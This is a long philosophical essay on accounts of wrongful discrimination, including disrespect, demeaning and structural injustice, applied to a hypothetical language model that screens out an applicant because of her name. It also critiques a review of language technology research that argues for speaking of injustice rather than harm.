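In 1992, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander proposed an influential account based on disrespect. He argued that discrimination is wrong when someone judges a person to have less moral worth than she has and treats her accordingly. On his view, such treatment is wrong "regardless of the gravity of its effects", so harm isn't necessary for discrimination to be wrong.

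A belief that people are morally inferior can make discrimination disrespectful only if it influences the act. Thomsen imagines two people who discriminate in the same way for the same statistical reasons. One of them also believes that the people affected are morally inferior, but this belief plays no part in the decision. It would be strange to call only that person's act disrespectful.

Lippert-Rasmussen objected to Alexander's account with two cases. Suppose that animals have the same moral status as humans. The Inegalitarian Experimenter has good but misleading evidence that animals matter less, and performs painful experiments on them for a small benefit to humans. The Egalitarian Experimenter does the same while knowing that animals are our equals. Alexander's account implies that only the Inegalitarian Experimenter acts disrespectfully. Yet if either acts worse, it seems to be the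 Egalitarian Experimenter.

The objection doesn't depend on animals. An employer who knows that women are men's equals but fires them because he dislikes them doesn't seem to act better than one whose upbringing taught him that women matter less. Alexander has since given up the account.

### Giving people's interests too little weight

Eidelson sees disrespect as a failure in how someone deliberates, whether or not they hold a false belief. Respecting a person as an equal requires trying to find out what her interests are and giving them the same weight as other people's, unless there is a good reason to discount them. Discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows a failure to do this, even if it harms no one. Both experimenters fail in this way because they give the animals' pain too little weight.

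"Too little" weight is hard to define. Thomsen imagines two employers who favour group B over group D. One gives the interests of Ds half the weight they deserve and those of Bs their full weight. The other gives the interests of Ds their full weight and those of Bs double. If we compare the weight given to Ds with the weight they deserve, only the first employer disrespects them, although Ds seem to have the same complaint against both. If we instead compare it with the weight given to Bs, both employers disrespect Ds, but this comparison also wrongly implies that firefighters who rescue babies before parrots disrespect the parrots, even if babies matter more.

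Thomsen therefore compares ratios. Let *a* be the weight that someone's interests actually have and *g* the weight that the agent gives them. The agent disrespects D, compared with B, if

g(D) / a(D) < g(B) / a(B)

The ratios are 0.5 and 1 for one employer, and 1 and 2 for the other, so both employers disrespect Ds. For firefighters who weigh everything correctly, both ratios are 1.

Eidelson also offers an explanation for why the Egalitarian Experimenter seems worse. Someone who accepts that animals are equals and hurts them anyway shows contempt, which he considers an especially bad form of disrespect. Lippert-Rasmussen replies with another pair, Red and White, who both perform painful experiments on people, mainly out of conformity. Both have good but misleading evidence that Lancasters matter more than Yorks. Red experiments only on Yorks, and White only on Lancasters. White shows contempt,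 because she hurts the people she thinks matter more, but it isn't clear that she acts worse than Red. Even if this reply is right, it affects only Eidelson's claim about contempt, because Red and White both give their victims far too little weight and both act terribly.

Thomsen worries more generally that we may be reacting to the people in these cases and not to what they do. Someone who studies the evidence carefully and concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that fish have no moral status is merely unlucky. Someone who reaches that conclusion through careless reasoning deserves some blame, someone who distorts the evidence to fit a dislike deserves more, and someone who knows better and doesn't care deserves the most. Defenders of the disrespect account make much the same distinctions, but treat them as differences in how wrong the acts are. We can't easily tell from our reactions to the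 cases who is right.

To test this, Thomsen describes two researchers who could try out a cure on either human volunteers or rats. He assumes that rats matter less than humans and that testing on the volunteers would be permissible too. Both researchers choose the rats. One gives the rats' interests less weight than they deserve, and the other weighs them correctly. Thomsen doesn't think the disrespectful researcher acts any worse.

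But a researcher who respected rats properly would have made the same choice. Similarly, Adam gives Fatima's interests less weight but still invites her to his study group, as he would have if he had respected her properly. A defender of the disrespect account could therefore add that the discounting must change how the agent treats someone. This excludes Adam and the researcher but still covers a racist whose vote has no effect on the result, because he would have voted differently without the racism. However, the addition creates a problem. Suppose an employer fires a thief because she is a woman, but would have fired her for the theft anyway. His prejudice doesn't change what he does, so the firing would not be disrespectful on this account.

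Helen may not fit Eidelson's account either, as Thomsen points out. Perhaps she just doesn't want dark-skinned students around her, and wanting to avoid people isn't the same as giving their interests too little weight. Thomsen would prefer to avoid posh snobs, but hopes he doesn't count their interests for less. Helen even goes to some trouble to protect the applicants' interests. One could answer that she ignores their interest in a fair reading of their applications. Without some such answer, the account doesn't explain one of the best-known cases of harmless discrimination.

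### Whether a bad reason can make an act impermissible

Disrespect accounts depend on the assumption that a person's reasons for acting can affect whether the act is permissible. Alexander came to accept Scanlon's view that reasons generally can't do this, and concluded that the disrespect account therefore fails. Scanlon himself makes an exception for discrimination.

In *But Thinking Makes it So* (2025), the philosophers Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak offer an explanation of why discrimination is an exception. As Sangiuliano reports, they agree that bad attitudes don't generally make permissible acts wrong, but argue that when someone shows such attitudes by discriminating against members of a marginalised group, the act partly constitutes the group's lower social and moral standing.

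This seems to help with the worry that one person's contribution to an unjust society is too small to matter. That worry is about causes, but something can be part of a whole that would exist without it, as a tree is part of a forest. Similarly, a racist vote that changes nothing could still be part of the applicant's lower standing. On this account, then, an act can be wrong without harming anyone.

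Cullity and Wodak's explanation covers only marginalised groups. In *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, Bengtson imagines that the only racist in an otherwise egalitarian society kills someone because of the victim's race. The racism still seems to add to the wrong, although the victim's group has no lower standing that the killing could be part of. Some other account would have to explain that case.

### Demeaning people

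Hellman thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans someone. *Is Discrimination Harmful?* explains that, on her view, an act demeans a person if and only if it (a) expresses that she is not of equal moral worth and (b) comes from someone in a superior social position. What an act expresses depends on history and convention, and the person acting need not intend it. Firing a woman because of her sex is demeaning partly because sexists have so often treated women at work as inferior. Firing her because of the number of syllables in her surname is not demeaning, because there is no similar history of treating people as inferior on that basis.

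Harming someone is neither necessary nor sufficient for demeaning her. Hellman argues that an act can demean someone even if nobody finds out about it. She imagines an employer who is about to lose his job and has one last vacancy to fill. He secretly prefers men, so he passes over the women. She says this demeans the women because it would express denigration if people knew about it. But they would be learning that he preferred men, so the meaning of a secret act seems to depend on the agent's attitude.

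The power condition is also open to doubt. Moreau points out that a male student can demean a woman in his class by keeping her out of a study group because of her sex, even if neither has any power over the other. Hellman might reply that men's higher standing in society is enough to meet the condition.

Eidelson has a more serious objection, which Sangiuliano illustrates with a tourist who utters a slur without knowing that, by local convention, it expresses contempt. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist had no reason to know better, it is hard to see what he did wrong. If it hurts someone, the harm explains why it was wrong, and if he should have known better, his carelessness does. The convention itself doesn't seem to make the act wrong.

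One reply is that the meaning of an act is the attitude an observer could reasonably attribute to the agent, given the circumstances, rather than just a matter of convention. Nobody who understood the tourist's situation would attribute contempt to him, so he demeans nobody. This reply works for the tourist, but it is less clear what to say when observers reasonably attribute contempt to someone who feels none. If that person has wronged anyone, the wrong can't consist in contempt they don't feel.

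The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni gives harm a larger role. On this view, a demeaning act can cause expressive harm, which exists only because of what the act expresses. People have an interest in social recognition, meaning that others acknowledge their identity as valuable. An employer who holds a woman's sex against her sets back that interest and makes it harder for her to value herself. So harm can still make the act wrong, but we can't identify the harm without first knowing what the act means.

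Expressive harm explains ordinary sexist dismissals better than secret ones. Sangiuliano describes a woman whose employer convinces everybody that he fired her for poor work, when he did it because of her sex. She soon finds a better-paid job. It isn't obvious how a motive she never learns of could make it harder for her to value herself. If she has an interest in being valued, and not only in feeling valued, the employer did set back that interest, but that returns us to the dispute over whether unnoticed insults are harms.

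### Failing to treat people as equals

In *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau argues that discrimination wrongs people when it fails to treat them as the equals of others, and that it can do this in at least three ways. Any one of them is enough:

- *Social subordination.* The act helps to keep a group in a lower position in society, with less power and authority, or to make its needs invisible.
- *Deliberative freedom.* The act denies someone a freedom she has a right to, which is to decide how to live without always having to treat a trait such as her race as a cost.
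- *Basic goods.* The act leaves someone without something she needs in order to be, and be seen as, an equal in her society.

Some of Moreau's examples involve no ill will. Canada's mounted police once required officers to wear a Stetson, a wide-brimmed hat that a Sikh can't wear over a turban. Universities held meetings from four to six in the afternoon, when people who look after children have to leave. Moreau calls such practices structural accommodations. They suited nearly everyone in the job when they began, and they still looked neutral after other people arrived. In *Discrimination, Subordination and Deliberative Freedom* (2020), a reply to her critics, Moreau adds that many such policies send no demeaning message.

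Several critics, including Hellman and Sangiovanni, suspect that only subordination really matters in this theory. A good seems to count as basic because people who lack it have lower standing. Whether someone can ever forget about her race seems to depend on how widely others hold it against her.

Moreau replies that the complaints differ in who makes them and in what would put things right. When Indigenous people in Canada complain that their reserves lack clean water, getting water would meet that complaint even if their group remained subordinate in other ways. Indigenous women are worse affected than men, because without clean water they can't fulfil their cultural role as its keepers. This shows that the complaints are different, but it is weaker evidence that different things make the treatment wrong, since one kind of wrong can call for many remedies.

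Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, questions whether contributing to a bad social pattern makes an act wrong. Global warming is bad, but it doesn't follow that every flight is wrong. He also imagines an act of racial discrimination in the last days of apartheid, so outrageous that it helps to bring the system down. The act weakens subordination but is surely still wrong. Moreau could often answer that such an act denies its victim a basic good or a deliberative freedom, which is one advantage of having more than one explanation of why discrimination is wrong.

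Lippert-Rasmussen also asks why harm isn't on Moreau's list, since people who complain of discrimination nearly always complain partly about being worse off. Moreau says that her list may be incomplete, so harm could be added without giving up the rest. Under her current theory, harm is neither necessary nor sufficient to make discrimination wrong. But the wrongs she lists often involve harm too, since someone without clean water, for example, is worse off.

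Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025) make another pluralist proposal in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*. They argue that cases of wrongful discrimination share the flaw of being biased, rather than a single moral wrong. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who defines bias, roughly, as a systematic departure from some norm. Much bias is morally trivial, such as a teacher's habit of overrating neat handwriting by half a mark. Their account therefore needs other moral considerations, which could include harm, to explain why a particular bias matters.

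### When a language model does the rejecting

Suppose a language model leaves Leila off a shortlist because of her name. It may have no beliefs about her moral worth and may not weigh her interests at all. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have attitudes. If they have none, then the model itself does not disrespect Leila on either Alexander's account or Eidelson's.

Such a model also seems unable to wrong anybody. Wronging Leila means violating an obligation to her, and a program without attitudes probably has no obligations to her. But the employer does, and the company that built the model may too. We can therefore ask whether someone wronged Leila by using the model, and the accounts differ on what would settle that.

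#### The employer's deliberation

On Eidelson's account, we should look at how people decided to use the model. An employer who chose it because it rejects minority applicants clearly disrespects them. An employer also disrespects them if he learns that the model rejects them and keeps using it to avoid the trouble of replacing it, at least if he would have taken the same trouble to protect other applicants.

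Carelessness can be disrespectful too. According to Sangiuliano, Moreau has argued that people who discriminate indirectly often act negligently, because they fail to treat the interests of the disadvantaged group as equally important. An employer who spends weeks checking that a model saves money but never asks how it treats minority applicants seems to fit that description.

The case is harder if the employer is careful. Suppose he tests the model thoroughly with the best available methods, and the tests don't reveal the problem. He has given Leila's interests their full weight, but the model still rejects her because of her name. On Eidelson's account, his decision is then not wrong, and the developers' decisions may not be either. That is plausible as a claim about blame, but less satisfying as an answer to Leila, who may have lost a job because of her name and might reasonably think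 the employer owes her at least a second look once he finds out.

#### The meaning of the output

If a model writes a slur or repeats an insulting stereotype, it is in much the same position as the tourist, except that it may be incapable of knowing better. Some philosophers hold that expressing an attitude means showing that one has it and endorsing it. On that view, a model without attitudes can't express contempt, so it would be a mistake to read its output as an insult from the model, even if the words hurt.

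An observer might still reasonably attribute an attitude to the company. A tourist who learns what the word means will probably stop using it. But if a company knows that its model insults members of one group and leaves it running for millions of users, we can reasonably conclude that the company doesn't much care about that group. This version of the account applies to language models, but we can't apply it by reading the output alone, because it depends on what the company knew and did.

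A shortlist contains no insulting words, but we can still apply Hellman's test for secret acts, which depends on what Leila's rejection would express if people knew about it. If they knew only that the employer's system rejected her because of her name, many would think the rejection treated her as inferior. If they also knew that nobody intended this and that the employer had tested the system carefully, they might see it as a malfunction.

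For text, it may be easier to judge what an output expresses than what it causes. Wodak (2024), in *Regulating speech*, criticises the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan for relying on harm in her account of how ordinary speech can be wrong. He argues that showing such speech to be harmful is harder than she assumes, and does less to establish that the speech is wrong. It is also hard to show that a chatbot's stereotyped answer is harmful, since one person may read it and forget it. Practical guidance sometimes avoids choosing between expression and harm by defining harm broadly. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) proposes a principle of "discriminatory non-harm", which covers harassment that violates people's dignity or degrades their identity. Someone who follows it has to consider what an output expresses, but will report the result as a harm.

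#### The pattern of treatment

Moreau's account is easier to apply to software because it doesn't require anyone to have a bad attitude. She describes wrongful discrimination as "a shared social problem" that we can solve only by changing practices and institutions. A screening model could easily become a structural accommodation. For instance, if its developers train it on the records of people with unbroken careers, it may mark down everyone who took years off to care for a relative. And if members of a minority learn that such models reject applicants with names like theirs, they may have to consider hiding their names whenever they apply for a job, which burdens their deliberative freedom.

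Moving from the pattern to an individual act is still a problem, but less so for the company that supplies the model. A prejudiced manager affects one firm's hiring, but a company whose model screens applicants for a hundred employers may be responsible for a noticeable part of the pattern, even if each employer's share is tiny.

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) separates two objections to using predictive programs to distribute goods and opportunities. The first, which he defends, is that the programs may sustain patterns that undermine equality of status and opportunity. The second, which he doubts, is that the programs may wrong particular people by compounding earlier injustices against them. Neither objection depends on what anyone was thinking.

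Hellman thinks both objections have force. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2024), she argues that decisions based on large amounts of data differ from older ones only in degree, but may compound more injustice than was possible before. She distinguishes two ways past injustice affects the data. Sometimes it makes the data inaccurate, as when a model learns from prejudiced managers' ratings, and better data would then help. In other cases it has left people with fewer skills or worse health, and even a perfectly accurate model would compound the injustice.

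Hellman's disagreement with Eidelson affects who has a complaint. Suppose an accurate model rejects an applicant because of her poor schooling. If only the pattern counts, she has much the same complaint as anyone else who wants a more equal society. If Hellman is right, the employer also has a reason not to do this to her in particular, though other reasons may outweigh it.

#### Bias without attitudes

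Munch and Steglich-Petersen's account seems to fit software best, because it allows a thing to be biased without having attitudes. Bathroom scales are biased if they always read two kilos too heavy. A model that marks down applicants with certain names departs systematically from the norm of judging applicants by their qualifications. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) adds that we need to find the causes of such discrimination to prevent it and make appropriate reparations, and that the bias may lie in the algorithm itself as well as in the data. But Munch and Steglich-Petersen don't treat bias as a moral wrong in itself, so finding bias in a model doesn't settle whether anyone has wronged Leila.

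Lippert-Rasmussen concludes in *Wrongful Discrimination* that accounts based on harm, disrespect and social relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain more familiar kinds, and that no account with a single wrong-making feature is likely to succeed. Leila's case seems to support him. Suppose she had already taken a better job, the employer had tested the model carefully, and nobody ever learned why it rejected her. She loses nothing overall, nobody gave her interests too little weight, and she keeps all her basic goods. If the model is also the only one of its kind, it adds almost nothing to any wider pattern. The model has still discriminated against her in the descriptive sense, at least on the causal reading, and someone ought to fix it, but perhaps nobody has wronged her.

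## The argument that research on language technology should speak of injustice

Most of the accounts of wrongful discrimination discussed so far try to explain what is wrong with a single act, such as a vote or a rejection. Schulz and colleagues instead examine a research field, asking how people who build and test language technology describe discrimination, what they think causes it, and what they propose to do about it. They conclude that the field relies too heavily on the word "harm" and should speak of injustice instead. They support this with a review of papers and a philosophical argument, and one could accept either without the other.

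### What researchers wrote in 2022

Schulz and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics research, for papers from 2022 with words such as "bias", "stereotype", "fairness" and "discrimination" in their titles or abstracts. They report 84,000 papers for that year, which seems far too high and may be the size of the whole archive. The search returned 646 papers. Two readers then checked the abstracts, and the introductions where necessary, and kept 207 papers about discrimination by language systems. They drew 50 of these at random and coded them in detail.

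When the 50 papers said what was bad about a system's behaviour, they most often called it harmful, and the harm nearly always came from the system's output. Only 22 papers included any attempt to explain their moral claims, and only 25 cited any non-technical work on the subject. The usual account was that biased training data produces a biased system, which then does something bad, but most papers didn't say to whom or in what situation. In 49 papers, the main contribution was a technical solution or a way of measuring bias, while the other paper discussed rules for developing and using language technology.

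"Harm" was not among the search words, so the choice of search words can't explain why it turned up so often. The frequency of "bias" is less surprising because it was one of them.

The sample is small, so if 22 of 50 papers explain their moral claims, the share among all 207 could be anywhere from about a third to a little over half. The reviewers had to replace 14 of the papers they first drew because those were off topic. The review also covers a single year, and ChatGPT came out only that November, so the review offers little evidence of how researchers discuss current systems.

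The choice of archive matters more. Schulz and colleagues expect the objection that engineers naturally propose engineering solutions. They reply that the field as a whole should also study the social causes of discrimination, and that this work seems to be missing. But their review left out conferences on the ethics of computing, such as FAccT, where researchers would probably send such work. Diberardino and colleagues, for example, presented their paper on harms and wrongs at FAccT. The review is decent evidence of what engineers wrote for one another in 2022, but not that nobody was studying the social causes of discrimination.

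### An earlier survey

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 146 papers they could find on bias in language systems from before May 2020. They compared each paper's stated motivation with the technique it proposed. About a third of the papers showed no apparent moral concern, and often cited only system performance. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Others measured stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words, and justified this by citing hypothetical effects on CV screening, which they didn't measure.

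Blodgett and colleagues nevertheless kept the word "harm". They asked researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They also asked them to treat demeaning or stereotyped depictions of a group as harmful in themselves, even if nobody loses a job because of them, and to learn from the communities that language systems affect.

One of their examples suggests that a new word alone would not solve the problem, because researchers can use "injustice" as loosely as "harm". They quote a 2019 paper that warns of language systems "scaling up social injustice", and they complain that it never defines injustice. But Schulz and colleagues noticed that papers about fairness and papers that distinguished types of harm had clearer explanations than most, which they attribute to the literature that such papers could cite. Philosophers have written a great deal about injustice,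 so the change might help for the same reason if researchers draw on that work.

Researchers don't seem to have broadened their idea of bias much since. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) extends the 2020 survey to large language models and other AI. It covers ten years of research and finds that conceptions of bias are narrow and centred on gender.

### The case against "harm"

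Schulz and colleagues first argue that neither "bias" nor "harm" can explain what is wrong with discrimination. A system can be biased without anyone being worse off or having a complaint. "Harm" is a somewhat better explanation, since most people agree that technology shouldn't hurt anyone, but some harms, such as those from accidents and fair punishments, are not wrongs. They also think that discrimination can occur with no clear harm.

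They then argue that the word "discrimination" leads researchers to look in the wrong place. People often think of discrimination as something one prejudiced person does to another. Researchers who look for harm similarly treat a language system as an agent whose output hurts its user. They blame its training data as one might blame a bigot's upbringing, and try to correct its "beliefs". This makes them less likely to ask who labelled the data, who bought the system, or what the buyer wants it for.

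Schulz and colleagues also object to treating discrimination as a safety problem. We can easily agree on what makes an automatic door safe, but societies still disagree about what counts as discrimination. Schulz and colleagues think people should decide that question democratically, but a company settles it when it builds one answer into software that millions of people use.

The point about attention is a causal claim that their review can't test. The papers from 2022 discuss harm and propose technical fixes, but the first need not cause the second. Engineers may propose fixes because they are trained to build things and have to publish and win funding, pressures that the authors describe. The word "harm" also doesn't limit anyone to a system's users. People readily speak of the harm that pollution does to a town or that a bad job does to a worker.

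### The data labellers in Nairobi

Their main example of discrimination without clear harm comes from a TIME investigation by Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. In late 2021 OpenAI signed contracts with Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen of Sama's workers read and labelled passages that described sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for such text, and the detector later became part of ChatGPT. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that its fee covered all its costs, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

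Schulz and colleagues say that this job was well paid "in the local context of Angola", apparently meaning Kenya, so it is hard to claim that the workers suffered economic harm. The workers may have suffered psychological harm, but Schulz and colleagues think the work would be unjust even without it, because the arrangement grew out of colonial exploitation and distributes goods and opportunities unfairly. Offering the workers therapy would treat the psychological harm but would not correct that injustice.

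The actual case is a poor example of a harmless wrong. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a passage he had read. The pay was not clearly good either. Most of the workers were junior labellers, who earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, but that figure may be before tax, so the comparison is rough.

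The example is better if we suppose that the workers label dull, inoffensive text for the same pay. Whether the job then harms them depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what they would otherwise have earned, it probably doesn't. When Sama ended the work early, it moved most of the actual workers to projects that paid less, and others lost their jobs. One worker said of the labelling that "it was a way to provide for our families".

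Compared with a fair wage, the job may well harm the workers. If a fair wage would be $5 an hour and a worker takes home $1.50, she is $3.50 an hour worse off than she should be. But to choose $5 or any other figure, we must already have decided what she is owed. We count the shortfall as a harm because we think the wage is unjust, so the harm can't also be what makes the wage unjust. Schulz and colleagues have a good point here, even though someone who uses the fair-wage baseline can still say that the workers were harmed.

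### Discrimination or exploitation

It is less clear that the labellers suffered discrimination. To discriminate against them, Sama or OpenAI would have had to treat them worse because of a trait such as race or nationality. The companies presumably chose Nairobi because wages are low there. An American doing the same job in Nairobi would probably have earned the same, and a Kenyan doing it in San Francisco would have earned much more. This suggests the workers' pay depended on where they lived and what other jobs they could get.

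Schulz and colleagues can include the case because they define discrimination as wrongfully treating people differently, without mentioning a trait. But that makes the definition too broad, as it would also cover the judge who gives one of two burglars an extra year because of a toothache.

A better argument would rely on history. Colonial governments openly discriminated against Africans, and if this helps explain why wages in Nairobi are low, a company that pays the going rate may compound the earlier injustice, in Hellman's sense. It might even discriminate indirectly by Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. But then much ordinary trade with former colonies would be discriminatory too, including trade that people there badly want.

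"Exploitation" seems a more natural word than "discrimination" for how the labellers are treated. To exploit someone is, roughly, to take unfair advantage of her, and she can still gain from the deal. According to *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025), philosophers have often defined exploitation by the transaction alone, treating the surrounding injustice as irrelevant. With an account that included this injustice, Schulz and colleagues could say nearly everything they want to say about the labellers without calling their treatment discrimination.

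They would still need to say why the wage is unjust. They base their moral claims on a deliberately thin idea of democracy, in which all members of a society should have equal rights and equal opportunities to participate. But a company in San Francisco and a worker in Nairobi don't belong to the same democratic society. To call the wage unjust, we need a principle about what people in different countries owe one another, which equality among fellow citizens doesn't provide.

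The philosophers' invented cases better support the claim that harm isn't necessary for discrimination. The racist voter whose vote changes nothing plainly discriminates but doesn't harm the applicant. The same is true, or nearly so, of the model that rejects Leila because of her name after she has taken a better job. However, both cases concern one person or one system treating one applicant badly, which is the picture of discrimination that Schulz and colleagues find too narrow. Someone who finds these cases convincing could conclude with Eidelson that discrimination is wrong because of how people deliberate. Even if harm isn't necessary, we need a further argument to show that we should look at social structures.

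### Structural and systemic injustice

The earliest use of "structural injustice" that Estlund (2020) could find is in an October 1971 *New York Times* report about Catholic bishops who wanted the Church to count the injustice of major social institutions as a kind of sin. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young later made the idea central to her work. One of her examples is Sandy, a single mother who comes close to homelessness because of low pay and other ordinary circumstances, though nobody in particular has wronged her.

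Schulz and colleagues take their version from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who starts from social practices. In *Agency under Structural Constraints in Social Systems*, Haslanger (2024) describes a practice as a learned pattern of behaviour that lets people use shared meanings to coordinate around something they value or want to avoid. For example, each culture regards only some edible things as food. Farmers grow those things, shops sell them, and people come to like them, until the division between food and non-food seems natural.

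Practices put people into positions, and a structure is a network of these positions and the relations between them. A parent can give permission for her son to go on a school trip, but the boy's friend can't, even if he signs the same form. The difference comes from their positions in relation to the boy, not from what they are like as individuals.

According to the definition Schulz and colleagues quote, structural injustice occurs when the practices behind a structure distort people's understanding of what is valuable, or organise people in ways that are "unjust/harmful/wrong", for instance by distributing resources unjustly. The injustice is also systemic when the unjust structure is part of a complex system that adapts, reinforces itself and shapes people to fit it.

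In *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values* (2023), Haslanger gives an example of a self-reinforcing system. A community lets Nestlé drain local springs to bottle the water. The public supply gets worse, so people have a good reason to buy bottled water, and their purchases make the decision to let Nestlé take the water seem sensible. Everyone acts reasonably in the circumstances, and their combined actions keep the system going.

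Hiring could work in a similar way if a language model marks down applicants with career gaps. Mothers who took time off learn that they have little chance and stop applying for the better jobs. The next model is trained on records with even fewer successful applicants who have gaps, so it marks them down further. This can happen even if nobody involved thinks badly of mothers, and testing any one rejection would not reveal the loop.

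### When a more accurate system makes things worse

Schulz and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with facial recognition. Such systems have often worked worse for women and people of colour, and worst for women of colour, so critics have called for more varied training data. But a state that oppresses a minority could use an accurate system to find the minority's members more efficiently, so correcting the bias might leave them worse off. Language technology can raise the same problem. If a translation system handles a minority's language badly, better training data would help its speakers use public services, but might also help the police read their messages.

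Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, suggest a less dramatic case in which other drivers are more likely to sue Black drivers. An insurer's algorithm could then accurately predict that Black drivers cost more to insure, and charge them more. They argue that we should judge an algorithm by whether its use increases or reduces existing racial inequality.

These examples are persuasive evidence that an accurate system can contribute to discrimination. They aren't a reason to give up the word "harm", though, because the people in them plainly end up worse off. Schulz and colleagues even write that a more balanced dataset "might even increase harm for a minority". Kassam and Marino, who also take a structural view, want norms that focus on "effects and harms over reasons and intentions". Someone who speaks only of harm can describe all of this, as long as they look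 beyond the system's users.

Schulz and colleagues add that facial recognition systems are inherently unjust because they categorise people by facial features, including skin colour. That seems too strong, since a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face checks whether one face matches another and doesn't need to assign anybody to a racial group.

### Whether injustice passes the same test

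Like harm, structural injustice seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination. Bengtson's racist killer in an otherwise egalitarian society commits wrongful discrimination without any unjust structure. Sandy suffers a structural injustice, at least in Young's view, but it isn't obvious that anyone discriminates against her.

"Injustice" can also have a broader meaning, in which anyone who wrongs a person treats her unjustly. Wrongful discrimination against someone then always involves injustice, but this is true by definition and doesn't explain why the discrimination is wrong. Injustice in this sense still isn't sufficient for discrimination, as the employer's broken promise to Leila shows.

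Schulz and colleagues could reasonably reply that they recommend injustice as a guide for research, not as a definition of discrimination. But a guide doesn't have to be necessary or sufficient for what it helps us find, so "harm" could be a good guide too. The choice would then depend on which word helps researchers notice more of what matters, and nobody seems to have tested that.

"Harm" and "injustice" are also hard to separate. Haslanger says in a footnote that she uses "injustice" very broadly, to include social harms in general. Under that usage, a researcher who switches from "harm" to "injustice" expands the old vocabulary but doesn't replace it.

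Harm has an even larger role in the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's chapter in Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). To identify a structural injustice, Wolff says, we have to find a social structure, show that it has led to harm, and judge that the harm is unjust. We need the last step because some structural harms may not be unjust. If millions of people start to shop online, many existing shops will lose business, but perhaps nobody has treated their owners unjustly. If wrongful discrimination were a kind of structural injustice in Wolff's sense, harm would be necessary for it after all.

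Wolff qualifies this by agreeing with Young that the threat of harm can be enough. This may be the most useful point the structural view adds to Leila's case. Suppose many employers use models that mark down applicants with names like hers. She has already found a better job and loses nothing this time, but she belongs to a group whose members can't rely on their applications being judged fairly when they next need work. She can reasonably complain about that. A defender of the harm-based account could agree, and say that the threat matters because of the harm that could follow.

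Philosophers of structural injustice sometimes face the same complaint that Schulz and colleagues make about engineers. In *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, Bufacchi (2024) objects that the political theorist Maeve McKeown explains the structural part of the idea well but takes for granted what makes something an injustice.

Schulz and colleagues would keep the word "harm" for the damage or suffering of particular people and groups, and use "injustice" to say what is wrong with discrimination in general. Their proposal is therefore milder than their stated wish to "replace the notion of harm with that of injustice" suggests.

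### Whether anyone could measure it

A practical objection is that injustice is harder to measure than harm. A tester can collect a thousand outputs from a language model and ask people to mark the harmful ones. To find out whether the model helps maintain an unjust structure, she would need to know who uses it and for what, how different groups fare over several years, and how they would have fared without it. She could compare wages or hiring rates, but many things besides the model affect these. A developer may not even know which companies use its model to screen applicants.

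It would also be hard to agree on a standard. Haslanger holds that values such as justice are partly indeterminate until people work them out in practice, and that what counts as an improvement depends heavily on local conditions. If she is right, no fixed set of test items could measure justice everywhere. She adds that we can criticise a practice without knowing what the best one would be. For example, people can see that a way of producing food exploits workers without a theory of the ideal farm.

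The comparison may also make harm seem easier to measure than it is. Schulz and colleagues point out that the connection between scores on bias measures and actual harm is unclear at best, so a researcher who has such a score may not have measured harm either. Some questions about structures need interviews and fieldwork more than scores. Blodgett and colleagues, for instance, want to know how communities become aware of language systems and whether they resist them. Engineers rarely have the training to find out, which is one reason Schulz and colleagues want them to work with people from other disciplines.

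### Keeping both words

Diberardino and colleagues offer an alternative that is easier to apply: researchers should keep "harm" and "wrong" as separate terms and use both. When designers have to choose between conflicting interests, they should first avoid harms that are also wrongs, and then foreseeable systematic harms. A program that calculates radiation doses for cancer patients may damage their bodies without wronging them, but its designers should still try to reduce the damage. Designers who asked only whether the program was unjust might overlook this damage.

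Diberardino and colleagues also advise against building any system that can reasonably be expected to wrong people. They define a wrong as morally indefensible treatment, which makes the advice close to a tautology. If a wrong included any treatment that is wrong in one respect, the advice would be far too strict, since almost any system with millions of users will wrong somebody in that sense. Designers still have to work out which treatment they could defend. That depends on the context, such as why a postcode correlates with race in a particular city, and Diberardino and colleagues recommend asking a wide range of the people affected.

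Diberardino and colleagues apply the distinction to a program that a large hospital system used to decide which patients should get extra care. The program used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was, and so gave Black patients less help than they needed. White patients who got more care as a result were not harmed, but Diberardino and colleagues think the program wronged them too, because it treated them unjustly. This claim is hard to accept because it isn't clear what anyone owed these patients and failed to give them.

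They suggest, more plausibly, that Black patients whose own care the program didn't affect may still have been wronged, because they relied on a health system that discriminated against people like them. If so, an investigator who counted only the patients who received worse care would leave out some of the people who were wronged.

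## Evaluations that count harmful outputs

An investigator who counts patients is at least counting people. Researchers who test language models for harm usually count outputs. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. *Choose a taxonomy.* The tester lists the kinds of output that will count as harmful, such as slurs, threats and stereotypes, and defines each kind.
2. *Write prompts.* The tester invents requests or takes them from real conversations. Some testers choose prompts that are likely to provoke a bad answer.
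3. *Collect outputs.* A model's choice of words is partly random, so the tester may need to run the same prompt several times.
4. *Judge them.* People, or a second language model, decide whether each output fits the taxonomy.
5. *Report the harm rate.* This is the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of outputs, often with a separate figure for each group.

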